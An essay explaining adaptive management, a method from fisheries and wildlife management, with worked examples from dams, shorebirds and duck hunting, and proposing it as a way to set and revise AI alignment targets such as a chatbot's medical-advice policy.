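# Adaptive management as an approach to aligning AI with diverse stakeholder needs

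## Background: uncertain effects and contested goals

Adaptive management is a method for making recurring decisions whose effects are hard to predict with confidence. Managers write down competing predictions, act, monitor the results, and adjust their decisions by rules they agreed on beforehand. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and wildlife. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave according to people's intentions or values, which includes choosing whose intentions and values count. Scholars have recently proposed adaptive management for governing AI. Few apply the term to alignment itself, though some alignment proposals have a similar structure.

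One example is how a widely used chatbot should answer medical questions. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about their health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, showing that health care accounts for more than 5% of all messages and that seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI has to choose a rule for these conversations. The chatbot could offer a likely diagnosis from the symptoms alone, give only general information and send the person to a doctor, or diagnose only once the person has shared medical records.

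Nobody really knows what effects each of these rules would have. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test were "highly problematic". The test graded the answers, but it did not measure what people do after reading them or what they would have done if the chatbot had declined to answer. They might have called a doctor in the morning or gone to a worse website. The effects may well differ from place to place. Healthcare Dive, citing OpenAI's figures, reported that in late 2025 ChatGPT received more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", areas more than half an hour's drive from a general or children's hospital. A refusal could do more harm there than near a clinic. The usage figures cannot show whether it would, because they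 cover only what people ask under the present rule.

It is also uncertain what the affected people want, and they do not all want the same thing. When OpenAI added a health tab to ChatGPT in January 2026 that could hold users' medical records, Axios found demand for more personal help alongside worries about safety and privacy. Two months earlier, OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction, revising its usage policies in what Fortune (2026) described as walking back medical advice. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice. A company can revise a rule often and still learn very little if nobody wrote down what each revision should change.

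### How developers shape behaviour

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. After this training, a model may produce repetitive or harmful text, so developers train it further. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses human ratings and an alternative that uses written principles.

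Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the leading companies' primary alignment strategy when the paper was written. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one by some criterion such as helpfulness. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that match the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If raters tend to prefer a confident diagnosis to a referral, the chatbot will drift towards confident diagnoses, whether or not this helps patients.

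Developers who use this procedure assume that one true scoring of answers lies behind everybody's choices, and they treat departures from it as noise. That is mostly harmless when raters are judging correct spelling. But if 60 raters in 100 prefer the diagnosis and 40 prefer the referral, the reward model will score the diagnosis somewhat higher, training will push the chatbot towards the higher score, and the 40 will look like people who made a mistake. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers who pool ratings from different sorts of people are already combining their preferences, but in a way that nobody can inspect.

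Written principles at least let people read the standard a model is trained to meet. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, revises it to fit one of the principles, and repeats the process with others, and developers train on the final versions. A model also compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its judgments replace human ratings. Someone still has to choose the principles, however, and the researchers who introduced the technique said they had chosen theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way", for research purposes.

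Instructions, preferences and written principles are all candidates for the *alignment target*, the thing with which developers try to align an AI system. One might hope to find a single target by asking people and adding up the replies. The trouble is that there are several respectable ways of adding up. Suppose 23 people rank the three medical rules in the pattern that Conitzer and colleagues use for an abstract example:

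| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Diagnosis | General information | Records first |
| 4 | Diagnosis | Records first | General information |
| 9 | General information | Records first | Diagnosis |
| 4 | Records first | Diagnosis | General information |
| 2 | Records first | General information | Diagnosis |

The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and "records first" wins with 25 points, against 24 for general information and 20 for diagnosis. Instant runoff eliminates "records first" because it has the fewest first places. Its six supporters' votes move to their next choices, and diagnosis beats general information by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers diagnosis to general information (12 to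 11), general information to "records first" (13 to 10), and "records first" to diagnosis (15 to 8), so every option loses to one of the others. The method resolves this by disregarding the narrowest majority, the one for diagnosis over general information, and general information wins.

The example illustrates a general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no procedure can meet three modest demands without making one person a dictator. It must accept any set of individual rankings and return a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options based only on how people rank those two. Designers usually give up the last demand, which makes many usable methods available. Preferences can therefore still be pooled, but whoever picks the method helps determine the target, and Conitzer and colleagues want developers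 to make that choice in a principled way.

### Stakeholders, and two kinds of dispute

A *stakeholder* is a person or group that can affect a decision or is affected by it, whether or not they have the authority to make it. The stakeholders in the medical rule include patients, doctors, regulators and OpenAI. They also include people who never use a chatbot but wait longer in an emergency department because of its advice to someone else. The people who rate answers are a much narrower group, and researchers have recruited them through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Small children are also stakeholders, and Conitzer and colleagues note that someone else may have to speak for them.

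Stakeholders can disagree about facts or about values. Two doctors may both want as few missed emergencies as possible, but one expects that a chatbot that refuses to diagnose will send people to a clinic, while the other expects them to stay at home. Observation could in principle settle that dispute. A patient who would give up some privacy for a quicker answer and a neighbour who would not may agree on every effect of every rule and still want different rules, because they value privacy and speed differently. A rough way to distinguish the two kinds of dispute is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all knew exactly what each option would do.

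Resource management has long distinguished disagreements about effects from disagreements about values. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, observes that stakeholders may agree on the scope of a problem, the objectives and the possible actions, yet still differ about how the system will respond. Monitoring can directly help with this kind of disagreement. Disagreements about values are different, and Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, warned that there are basic conflicts of interest that no analysis can resolve. In practice, the two kinds overlap. Someone who favours AI refusals for safety reasons has reason to reconsider if refusals turn out to hurt people, so evidence may narrow what looked like a conflict of values. Some of the conflict may remain, and how to handle it is a separate problem.

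### Where adaptive management came from

By the 1950s it was common to claim that managing fisheries, forests and wildlife was a proper science. A manager would estimate what a stock could yield and set the harvest to match. Walters dates serious doubts to the late 1960s and cites the collapse of the Peruvian anchoveta fishery as a gross case of apparent mismanagement.

The anchoveta is a small fish that factories turn into fish meal. Clark recounts in *The Lessons of the Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery* how the catch doubled every year from 100,000 tons in 1955 to 3.3 million in 1960. A 1965 assessment found the stock fully or almost fully exploited at 8 million tons a year, and the government introduced quotas and closed seasons. Later studies put the average yield at 10 million tons, after about three-quarters of the fish-eating birds had died. The government raised the quota in 1968, and the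 fleet caught about that much each year through 1971. At the end of 1971, the fishery looked like a model of success, biologically if not economically. Then almost no young fish joined the stock, and a severe El Niño, in which warm water replaces the cold, nutrient-rich water along the coast, crowded the adults against the shore. By mid-1972, only a small part of the stock was left.

A bad quota may not fully explain the failure. Clark, who worked for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, still considered the cause uncertain some years later. The failure might have been a freak event that heavy fishing made worse, or the assessments might have misdescribed the stock all along. The plan was not entirely rigid, since the quota did change. But the assessments did not allow for a large-scale change in the fish population's behaviour, and when one occurred, they were of little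 use.

By then, the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues were looking for an alternative. The group formed after a workshop in early 1974, with support from the United Nations' environment programme, and worked largely from the University of British Columbia and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, recall that the word "adaptive" came to Holling on a flight home from a meeting in Venezuela, and that the group's 1978 book was the first to use the term "adaptive management". Williams finds the idea earlier, in a 1957 work by the fisheries scientists Beverton and Holt, who described it without naming it.

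*Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978) opens with a list of myths, among them the belief that a development programme is a fixed set of actions that will not need extensive revision. Goals also change. In an industry that depends on a renewable resource, the goal may shift from stable employment to environmental standards and then to plain economic aims, and a design that treats the original goal as permanent can close off options that people later want. The group argued that trial and error works under three conditions: somebody survives the mistake to learn from it, the mistake does no irreversible damage, and the experimenter is willing to start again. Modern projects often fail to meet these conditions, sometimes only because so much money and prestige has gone into them.

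In Canadian forestry, spraying against the spruce budworm, an insect pest, saved the forests and many jobs. According to IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of adaptive management for officials and executives, prolonged spraying also left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by the time the public objected, there were few ways to stop, all of them costly. The IIASA group proposed designing policies so that people would discover their mistakes and could recover from them.

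Carl Walters, one of the group, did much of the mathematics. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, had already identified an awkward trap. A manager who follows the harvest policy that looks best on present data may bring the fishery to a steady state that is not the best one, and that also fails to produce the data which would reveal the error. Walters's 1986 book illustrates the point with the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Managers there had records of how many fish spawned and how many adults returned four years later, but only over a limited range. More than one curve fitted the records. In an exercise for the reader Walters gives two formulas, with *S* for spawners and *R* for returning adults, both in millions, and with random yearly variation left aside here:

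R = S × exp(1.96 − 0.44 S)

R = S ÷ (0.1237 + 0.1025 S)

At one million spawners, the formulas give 4.6 and 4.4 million returning fish, a difference that yearly variation of around 30% would hide. At three million spawners, they give 5.7 and 7.0 million, because crowding eventually reduces the number of returning fish in the first formula but only slows the increase in the second. A manager who keeps the number of spawners low could collect data for decades without being able to tell which formula is right.

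Walters proposed letting more fish spawn to see what happened. Some biologists strongly opposed this. They argued that further research on the causes of crowding would answer the question without disturbing the fishery, and that fishermen would protress because more spawners meant an immediate drop in their catch. Walters replied that small studies miss effects that appear only in large populations, such as outbreaks of disease on the spawning grounds. He took the objection about fishermen more seriously. They would bear the losses from the experiment, and better knowledge of salmon does not settle whether it is right to ask that of them.

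The medical chatbot presents a similar difficulty, because a developer whose model always refuses to diagnose will collect plenty of data on refusals and almost none on what effects diagnoses would have had. People who work on AI governance borrowed from ecology for a more general reason, because they see AI and the society using it as a complex system whose behaviour nobody can predict from its parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to draw on the principles of adaptive management from climate policy and environmental governance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) also starts from complexity, and recommends that regulators treat their rules as provisional and have the authority to adapt them to what they observe. Both papers address people who govern AI rather than those who train models.

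Some official frameworks already leave room for change. The risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023 describes itself as a "living document" and is numbered version 1.0, though the version number doesn't specify which results would call for a revision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* adds that regulators will need up-to-date information about what AI systems can do and what effects they have, and should expect abrupt changes that spread quickly to connected systems. Up-to-date information is hard to obtain. Peru's marine institute kept monthly records of the anchoveta fishery from 1960 onwards, but they undercounted small fish, whose absence in 1972 signalled the fishery's collapse.

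## What adaptive management is, and when it applies

Peru monitored its anchoveta and revised its quotas. Those steps alone are not adaptive management, although many managers think they are. The US Interior Department, which looks after about a fifth of the country's land, wanted one working definition of the term for all its bureaus. In its technical guide, *Adaptive Management*, Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009) complain that managers refer to the method far more often than they carry it out.

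### The definition

It took the definition from the US National Research Council's *Adaptive Management for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), a report that advised the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs dams, levees and shipping channels. The Council described a process in which managers facing uncertainty keep their decisions flexible and adjust them as they better understand the outcomes of their actions and other events. Careful monitoring advances scientific understanding and helps managers adjust their policies. The Council distinguished this process from trial and error. It considered adaptive management worth doing if it helps to meet environmental, social and economic goals, adds to knowledge and reduces tensions among stakeholders, and did not treat learning as the goal.

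This definition is too broad on its own. A harbour master who dredges a channel, measures its depth and dredges again could satisfy most of it. The National Research Council narrowed the idea by listing six elements: objectives that people regularly revisit, at least one model of the system, a range of possible actions, monitoring, a way to use what people learn in later decisions, and a structure in which stakeholders take part. "Model" here means a *system model*, a description that predicts how the managed system will respond to an action. It may be a computer program or a few sentences.

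Williams and colleagues kept the Council's wording but built a stricter procedure around it. They treat adaptive management as a kind of *structured decision making*, which separates objectives, options, predicted consequences and trade-offs, and works through them in order. Adaptive management differs from other kinds in that similar decisions recur, so managers can use the results of earlier decisions to improve later ones.

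The two works differ on how much people must agree at the start. The Council asked participants to agree at least on the questions they would investigate, and observed that they would need the method less if they fully agreed on goals. Williams and colleagues want agreement on measurable objectives before the first decision, although people may revise them later. This requirement is hard to avoid, because a dam operator who doesn't know whether to manage the river for bass or for electricity can learn how a release of water affects both but can't judge whether the release succeeded. But the requirement means that the method starts only after some of the hardest bargaining is over.

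### Nine steps at one dam

The guide breaks the process into nine steps, five to set it up and four that repeat. *Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2012), a companion guide with worked cases, describes a project that shows all nine, at the R.L. Harris Dam on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama. The river has 57 native fish species, five of which live nowhere else. The electricity company that owns the dam released water in two pulses a day of four to six hours each, and almost none in between, so the river bed below the dam dried out daily. Regulators typically prescribe one fixed pattern of releases when they renew a dam's licence, but the participants at Harris have used adaptive management since 2005.

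1. *Involve the stakeholders.* Neutral facilitators ran workshops and polls. The participants then set up a board that included government agencies, conservation groups, boaters, anglers, property owners and the electricity company, and the organisers tried to balance the seats so that no single viewpoint would dominate the voting.
2. *Agree on measurable objectives.* The workshops produced ten. Generating power and keeping the reservoir high conflicted with protecting fish and providing enough water for boats downstream, and everyone gave up a little to reach a starting point.
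3. *List the possible actions.* There were four options for the daily pattern of releases, four for periods of steady flow while fish spawn, and two for boating, which makes 32 combinations on paper. One daily option was to carry on as before. The company proposed another, which kept the two pulses but held the river to at least 75% of its natural flow, as measured on a stretch without a dam.
4. *Build models that express different ideas about the system.* Scientists suspected that low water, unstable flow and altered temperatures were all harming fish. In simplified form, if unstable flow is the main problem, steady releases in spring should produce many more young fish. If temperature is the main problem, steady releases at the wrong temperature should help much less.
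5. *Plan the monitoring.* The scientists decided how to sample the fish, and how to record the water's depth and speed and the type of river bed at the same sites.
6. *Choose an action.* The board negotiated a first set of releases: pulses that left more water in the river, periods of steady flow in spring and summer, and enough water for boating in October.
7. *Monitor the results.* At least twice a year, crews stun fish with an electric current at randomly chosen sites, then net, identify, count and measure them. They do the same on stretches of river that the dam does not affect.
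8. *Assess.* Scientists compare the counts with the predictions, and put more confidence in the models that predicted well and less in the others.
9. *Repeat.* Managers return to step 6 with their revised view of the river and, less often, go all the way back to step 1. By 2012 the scientists had changed their sampling to allow for fish that the crews failed to detect, and a review of the objectives and options was due.

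Williams and Brown write that managers and stakeholders would be able to adjust the releases "as needed", which leaves a good deal to their discretion. Williams and colleagues want managers to ask whether they have identified thresholds for changing course, and what they will do when they reach one. A *trigger* is a monitoring result, specified in advance, that obliges people to make a stated change. The Harris board might commit to lengthening the steady period if, two springs in a row, crews find fewer young bass than a minimum the board set before they went out.

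### The parts it cannot do without

A programme could follow all nine steps without anyone learning anything. In *Governing for Learning*, an article for people who run conservation programmes, Johnson and Pine say the steps must include rival hypotheses about how the system will respond, actions that can distinguish between those hypotheses, monitoring that can check their predictions, and a way for the results to change later decisions.

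A dispute in Delaware Bay, on the US east coast, shows why each is necessary. Red knots, shorebirds that migrate to the Arctic, stop at the bay every May to eat horseshoe crab eggs. When counts of the birds fell, bird groups blamed crab fishing, while fishermen's groups blamed something else. Williams and Brown recount how scientists turned the dispute into three hypotheses. A shortage of spawning crabs might greatly reduce both the birds' survival and their breeding, mainly reduce their breeding, or do neither. These hypotheses are useful together because each predicts a different response to a change in the crab harvest. If two models predict the same response to every available action, knowing which is right will not help anyone manage the system, even if the models describe it quite differently.

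Managers also have to choose actions whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is right. If the fishery took nearly the same number of crabs every year, all three hypotheses could remain plausible indefinitely, much as the two salmon curves did on the Fraser River. The options in Delaware Bay ranged from a complete ban to a harvest of half a million crabs. The monitoring then has to be good enough to detect the effect. Observers had counted the birds from aircraft, with large errors, so the scientists recommended estimates based on marking and recapturing birds instead. Poor data can slow learning and can also lend support to the wrong action.

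The stakeholders linked results to action by agreeing to maximise the crab harvest only while the bay had more than 45,000 red knots. There were about 20,000 at the time. Each year, managers could look up the recommended harvest in a table, based on the numbers of crabs and birds and their current confidence in each hypothesis. Johnson and Pine write that a programme without such a rule has "data but no learning" years later.

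In *passive* adaptive management, managers take the action that looks best on present knowledge and learn from the results. In *active* adaptive management, they choose actions partly for what they can learn from them, and may accept worse results for a while. At Harris, an operator learning passively would adopt the most promising releases and count the fish, while one learning actively would alternate steady and pulsed releases from spring to spring to find out which produces more young bass.

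Managers with several similar sites can treat them differently at the same time. The Five Rivers project in coastal Oregon, which began in 1998, used three treatments for forest plantations: leaving the trees alone and closing the roads, thinning lightly and often, and thinning heavily before closing the roads for 30 years. Williams and Brown (2013) note in *Adaptive Management* that side-by-side trials also have a political advantage, because stakeholders who favour different actions can each see theirs tried without first agreeing on one.

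Authors differ on what counts as a passive programme. The National Research Council describes passive programmes as starting from a single preferred course of action, which seems to leave no room for rival hypotheses. Williams and Brown suggest that managers can still have rival hypotheses within one model if some number in it, such as a survival rate, is uncertain, because each possible value then serves as a hypothesis. A programme without at least this kind of uncertainty in its model is hard to distinguish from ordinary monitoring.

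### Seven questions to ask first

Johnson and Pine adapt screening questions from the Interior guide. The reasons in the right-hand column follow from the parts described above.

| Question | Why a "no" counts against adaptive management |
|---|---|
| Does the decision maker have legal authority over the problem? | Someone else controls the action that learning is meant to improve. |
| Will the decision recur? | There is no later decision to improve. |
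| Can stakeholders reconcile their values enough to agree on measurable objectives? | Nobody can say which result is better. |
| Can people list a finite set of options? | Nobody can compare the options or design a test of them. |
| Can scientists build plausible models and quantify the key uncertainties? | There are no predictions to check. |
| Can monitoring show the state of the system, test the predictions and measure progress? | A wrong prediction may look just like a right one. |
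| Can managers change later decisions because of what they learn? | They will learn and carry on as before. |

Johnson and Pine consider a single "no" reason to consider another method, even if the other six answers are "yes". A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. For example, excellent fish counts do not help an operator whose licence fixes the releases for decades.

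The alternative to adaptive management depends on which condition is missing. If people disagree about how to value the consequences, Johnson and Pine suggest multi-criteria decision analysis, in which participants score each option against each objective and assign each objective a weight. If people cannot agree even on the objectives or options, Williams and colleagues recommend conflict resolution. If monitoring isn't feasible, managers may have to rely on expert judgment. If managers already know what each action will do, they can choose the best one.

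Williams and colleagues argue that adaptive management is most valuable when data are sparse, in reply to managers who sometimes say they have too little data for modelling. But the uncertainty must be *reducible*, meaning that observation can shrink it. Experimenting with the gates of the Harris Dam, for example, won't make next year's rainfall above it any less uncertain. Scientists also can't write rival models of a possibility that nobody has thought of.

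Even reducible uncertainty may not be worth reducing. If the Harris board would choose the same releases whichever hypothesis were true, testing the hypotheses would cost money without changing the decision. Williams and colleagues use the term *value of information* for the improvement in results that managers can expect from knowing more, and they advise against adaptive management where that value is low. The answers also have to arrive in time to guide later decisions. Biologists can assess how ducks responded to one year's hunting rules before officials set the next year's, but a forester may wait decades to see the effect of thinning.

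Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer the seven questions in writing, and a senior manager to sign off the answers, before calling a programme adaptive. They expect this to eliminate most programmes that are adaptive only in name, but they base this on their own experience and offer no data. An agency determined to use the label might also learn to write plausible answers.

### How it differs from similar methods

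Trial and error also begins with an action and changes it when it fails, but it doesn't include a prediction. Suppose the Harris operator tries steady releases, finds few young bass and goes back to pulses. Steady flow may not help bass, or the cause may have been drought or water that was too cold. Without predictions, the operator has little to guide the next attempt. Williams and Brown concede that trial and error has often improved management, but they consider it slow and therefore costly. The National Research Council places adaptive management between trial and error and laboratory experiments, in which scientists control the conditions and repeat the test. Adaptive managers can seldom do either as thoroughly, so their conclusions are less certain.

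Adaptive management requires more than monitoring and adjustment. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, but it will work the same way for twenty years, however badly its settings suit the house. According to Williams and colleagues, many resource programmes work similarly. Managers count a fish stock, set the catch accordingly and never question their assumptions about the stock.

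In agile development, programmers produce software in short cycles. They release a small piece, hear from users and decide what to build next. Adaptive management also works in repeated cycles, and the Council sees what engineers call flexible planning as a relative of it. But an agile team mainly wants to learn what its customers want, and it can do that without stating a hypothesis about how the product affects them. A team that regularly gives two versions to randomly chosen groups, after predicting the difference and deciding how it will respond, is practising adaptive management even if it calls it something else.

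*Adaptive governance* is broader than adaptive management. It covers the institutions, laws and networks that let rules change with experience, including who takes part in decisions and who can overrule whom. An agency could have all of this without ever testing a hypothesis, but Johnson and Pine argue that adaptive management depends on it. For instance, adaptive management needs stable funding for monitoring, and managers who can admit that an earlier decision was poor without harming their careers.

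Scenario planning is for people who face a great deal of uncertainty and have little control. They describe several possible futures and prepare for each. A coastal town cannot experiment with the sea level, but it can plan for rises of half a metre and one metre. Williams and colleagues reserve adaptive management for cases where the uncertainty is just as great but managers can strongly influence the system. Williams and Brown suggest that managers facing climate change could combine the two methods by writing several scenarios and then using adaptive management to find out which one fits.

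Robust decision making means looking for an option that performs acceptably across many possible futures. This helps when evidence will come late, because users do not have to discover which future they are in. But it can conflict with adaptive management. A pattern of releases that produces a tolerable number of bass under every hypothesis is safe, but it may be a poor experiment because similar results make the hypotheses hard to tell apart.

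Under a common version of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle concerns what to do before the evidence is in and includes no procedure for gathering it. It can conflict with adaptive management, since a ban may prevent the observations that would show whether the ban was necessary. The two can also work together. Where the worst outcome would be unacceptable, such as the extinction of a species, Williams and colleagues suggest setting thresholds that keep managers well away from it, which leaves room to experiment within those limits. They add that managers should assess the risk of doing nothing, because it may be just as high.

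### Three hard cases

A five-year review clause gives legislators an occasion to learn from a law, but it does not by itself make the law adaptive. Legislators usually have not stated what they expect to happen, which rival prediction they would take seriously, or what finding would lead them to amend the law. If they also apply it everywhere on the same day, reviewers will have nothing to compare it with and will struggle to tell whether the law caused any change they see. To make the law adaptive, legislators could introduce it in some regions first, publish rival predictions, pay for the data, and state which results should lead to which amendments. Even then, the link between results and action would be weaker than at a dam, because a legislature generally cannot bind its successors.

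US agencies can use adaptive management better within existing law. Federal law requires an environmental impact statement before major projects. When an agency includes adaptive management in this document, Williams and colleagues want the statement to describe the initial actions, the results the agency expects from monitoring and the later actions it might take in response. The agency may then avoid preparing a supplementary statement whenever it changes course.

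Whether adaptive management applies to a dam depends on the decision being made. The choice to build a large dam is made once, and by the time the fish disappear, the valley is under water. But how much water to release is decided every day, and the Harris Dam is a good example of adaptive management. Williams and colleagues use the removal of a dam as their example of a decision that people can make only once, though an agency with many dams can learn from removing one before it decides about the next.

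Engineers can sometimes break a single large decision into stages. The National Research Council cites earlier advice to develop underground stores for radioactive waste this way, in deliberate and reversible steps, with even the end point depending on what people learn as they go. Staging postpones the irreversible part of a decision until people know more, but it does not make an irreversible choice adaptive.

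A company that patches its product after complaints is normally using trial and error. Suppose users complain that a chatbot refuses too many medical questions, so the developer loosens the rule and complaints fall. The developer cannot tell whether people are getting better care or are merely less annoyed, and someone harmed by a bad answer may never connect the harm with the chatbot. The same patch could be part of an adaptive programme if the developer wrote down both possibilities beforehand, gave the looser rule to a random half of users, measured what users did about their health, and decided in advance which results would make it keep or withdraw the looser rule. That much effort isn't worthwhile when nobody seriously doubts what a patch will do, as when it fixes a button that crashes an app.

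## How a programme learns: rival predictions, then revised goals

The scientists at the Harris Dam put more confidence in models that predict well and less in the others. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how much more and how much less. Managers give each rival system model a *hypothesis weight*, the probability that it is the right one in the set, so the weights always add up to one. When a monitoring result arrives, they recalculate each weight:

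new weight = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of old weight × likelihood over all the models)

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result if the model is right. Weight shifts from models that made the result improbable to models that made it fairly probable.

### One count and two models

In an invented example, managers open a liberal duck-hunting season, with many days and a high daily limit. If model A is right, hunting cuts deeply into the population and about 8.0 million ducks will return in spring. If model B is right, the ducks make up most of the losses and about 9.0 million will return. Weather and counting errors give both predictions a standard deviation of 0.5 million. Nobody has good reason to prefer either model, so each starts with a weight of 0.5. In spring, survey crews count 8.2 million ducks.

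That count lies 0.4 standard deviations from A's prediction and 1.6 from B's. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where *z* is the distance in standard deviations. This gives 0.923 for A and 0.278 for B:

new weight of A = (0.5 × 0.923) ÷ (0.5 × 0.923 + 0.5 × 0.278) ≈ 0.77

B keeps the other 0.23. Next year the managers start from these weights and repeat the calculation with the new count. Johnson and Pine want scientists in adaptive programmes to use this method instead of frequentist statistics, which they say tests each year's data afresh. A frequentist who tested model B on this one count would not reject it, because a miss of 1.6 standard deviations is not rare enough by the usual standard, and the same thing could happen the year after. This slightly overstates the contrast, since frequentists can pool several years of data. But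 managers can use a weight directly in a decision, which they cannot do with a verdict of "not rejected".

Suppose the stakeholders have agreed on a scale that combines the value of hunting now with the value of having ducks later. The table gives each season's payoff under each model, and the weighted average payoff that managers should expect.

| Season | Payoff if A is right | Payoff if B is right | Expected before the count | Expected after the count |
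|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Restrictive | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The count changed the better bet from a liberal season to a restrictive one, although B may still be right. A restrictive season becomes the better bet once A's weight exceeds four-sevenths (about 0.57), which would have happened with any count below roughly 8.4 million. The managers could have calculated that count threshold before the season opened and published it as a trigger.

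### What knowing more is worth

If the managers had known before the count which model was right, they would have chosen the restrictive season under A, for a payoff of 7, and the liberal season under B, for a payoff of 10. The two models were equally probable, so the expected payoff would have been 8.5. Without that information, the best they could expect was 7. The difference, 1.5, is the *expected value of perfect information*, which is the most that any research into the two models could be worth to them.

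A real survey is worth less than the ceiling because its counts may be misleading. One spring survey after a liberal season was worth about 0.95, averaged over all the counts the crews might have returned.

Suppose that both models predict the same number of ducks after a restrictive season, so managers can't tell from the count which model is right. With A's weight at 0.77, the restrictive season is the best choice for now, so passive managers will choose it every year and the weight will stay at 0.77. Walters and Hilborn found the same problem in fisheries. Active managers would also consider what they could learn from one more liberal season. It would lower this year's expected payoff by 1.4 points (from 6.8 to 5.4), but the count would help them judge which model is right, which on average would raise the expected payoff of every later season by about half a point. The experiment is therefore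 worthwhile if the managers will use the answer for at least three later seasons.

Active managers choose the season that maximises a sum:

expected payoff this season + expected payoff of later seasons, given the weights that this season's result will produce

Passive managers treat the weights in the second term as fixed, while active managers allow for changes in them. Active managers still do not value knowledge for its own sake. As one weight approaches 1, there is less left to learn, and passive and active programmes make the same choices.

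### Four models of the mallard

American managers have used this method to regulate duck hunting since 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sets limits on hunting dates, season length and the number of ducks each hunter may take per day in each of four flyways, the broad migration routes that divide the country from the Atlantic to the Pacific. The states choose their seasons within those limits. A working group of federal, Canadian and flyway representatives had been reviewing the science since 1992. A political controversy in 1994 led managers to overhaul how they made decisions, and the result was the new programme, *adaptive harvest management*.

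The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season* (2024) lists four sources of uncertainty. Rain changes the number of prairie ponds, where ducks breed. Managers can set the season but not the number of birds hunters shoot. Surveys give an imprecise count. Finally, biologists disagree about how ducks respond to hunting. The weights deal with this last uncertainty. The other three make it harder to resolve, because a poor spring can have many causes.

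The programme concentrated on the mallard, which makes up a large part of the American duck harvest, and especially on mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting deaths are *additive* or *compensatory*. If they are additive, they come on top of the deaths that would have happened anyway. If they are compensatory, fewer ducks die of natural causes after hunters have thinned the population, so hunting reduces the population by less than the number of ducks killed. Biologists also disagreed about the strength of *density dependence*, the tendency of ducks to breed less successfully when there are many of them. Where it is strong, a reduced population recovers fast and can support heavier hunting.

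Two views on each point make four models. Additive deaths with weak density dependence call for the most cautious hunting rules, and compensatory deaths with strong density dependence allow the most generous. Each model began with a weight of 0.25. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, report what happened over the next five years:

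| Hunting deaths | Density dependence | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Strong | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Additive | Weak | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.25 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.25 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

One spring's count all but eliminated the compensatory models, which waterfowl biologists had argued over for years. That is suspiciously fast, and Johnson and colleagues gave a reason. The calculation allowed for errors in counting ducks and ponds and for variation in the harvest, but it treated each model's survival and breeding formulas as exact, so the predictions looked more precise than they were. A programme that understates its errors will draw conclusions quickly, and some of them will be wrong. In the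 invented example, halving the standard deviation to 0.25 million would have raised model A's weight from 0.77 to 0.99 for the same count of 8.2 million.

Something similar may have happened with density dependence. Johnson (2011) reports in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* that by 2007 the weights favoured weak density dependence over strong, although the strong version had a weight of 0.92 in 2000. The additive hypothesis remained favoured. Because the two favoured hypotheses were now the cautious ones, the programme's harvest policy became more conservative than in its early years. This was single-loop learning working as designed, with evidence changing the weights and the new weights changing the rules.

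The reversal could mean that the weight of 0.92 was too high, or that the ducks had changed. Bayes' rule cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that one of the models is right and stays right. Johnson and colleagues had raised the second possibility in 2002. If thinning a crowded population saves other ducks from starvation or disease, but thinning a sparse one does not, hunting deaths should look compensatory when ducks are plentiful and additive when they are scarce. In that case, no single model in the set would stay right for long.

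They added two cautions. First, a weight measures how well a model predicts compared with its rivals, so the best of four bad models can end up with nearly all the weight. Second, managers do not assign seasons at random but tend to open liberal ones when ducks and ponds are abundant. Years with different rules therefore also differ in other ways, and the weights may partly reflect those differences.

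### Was the answer worth having?

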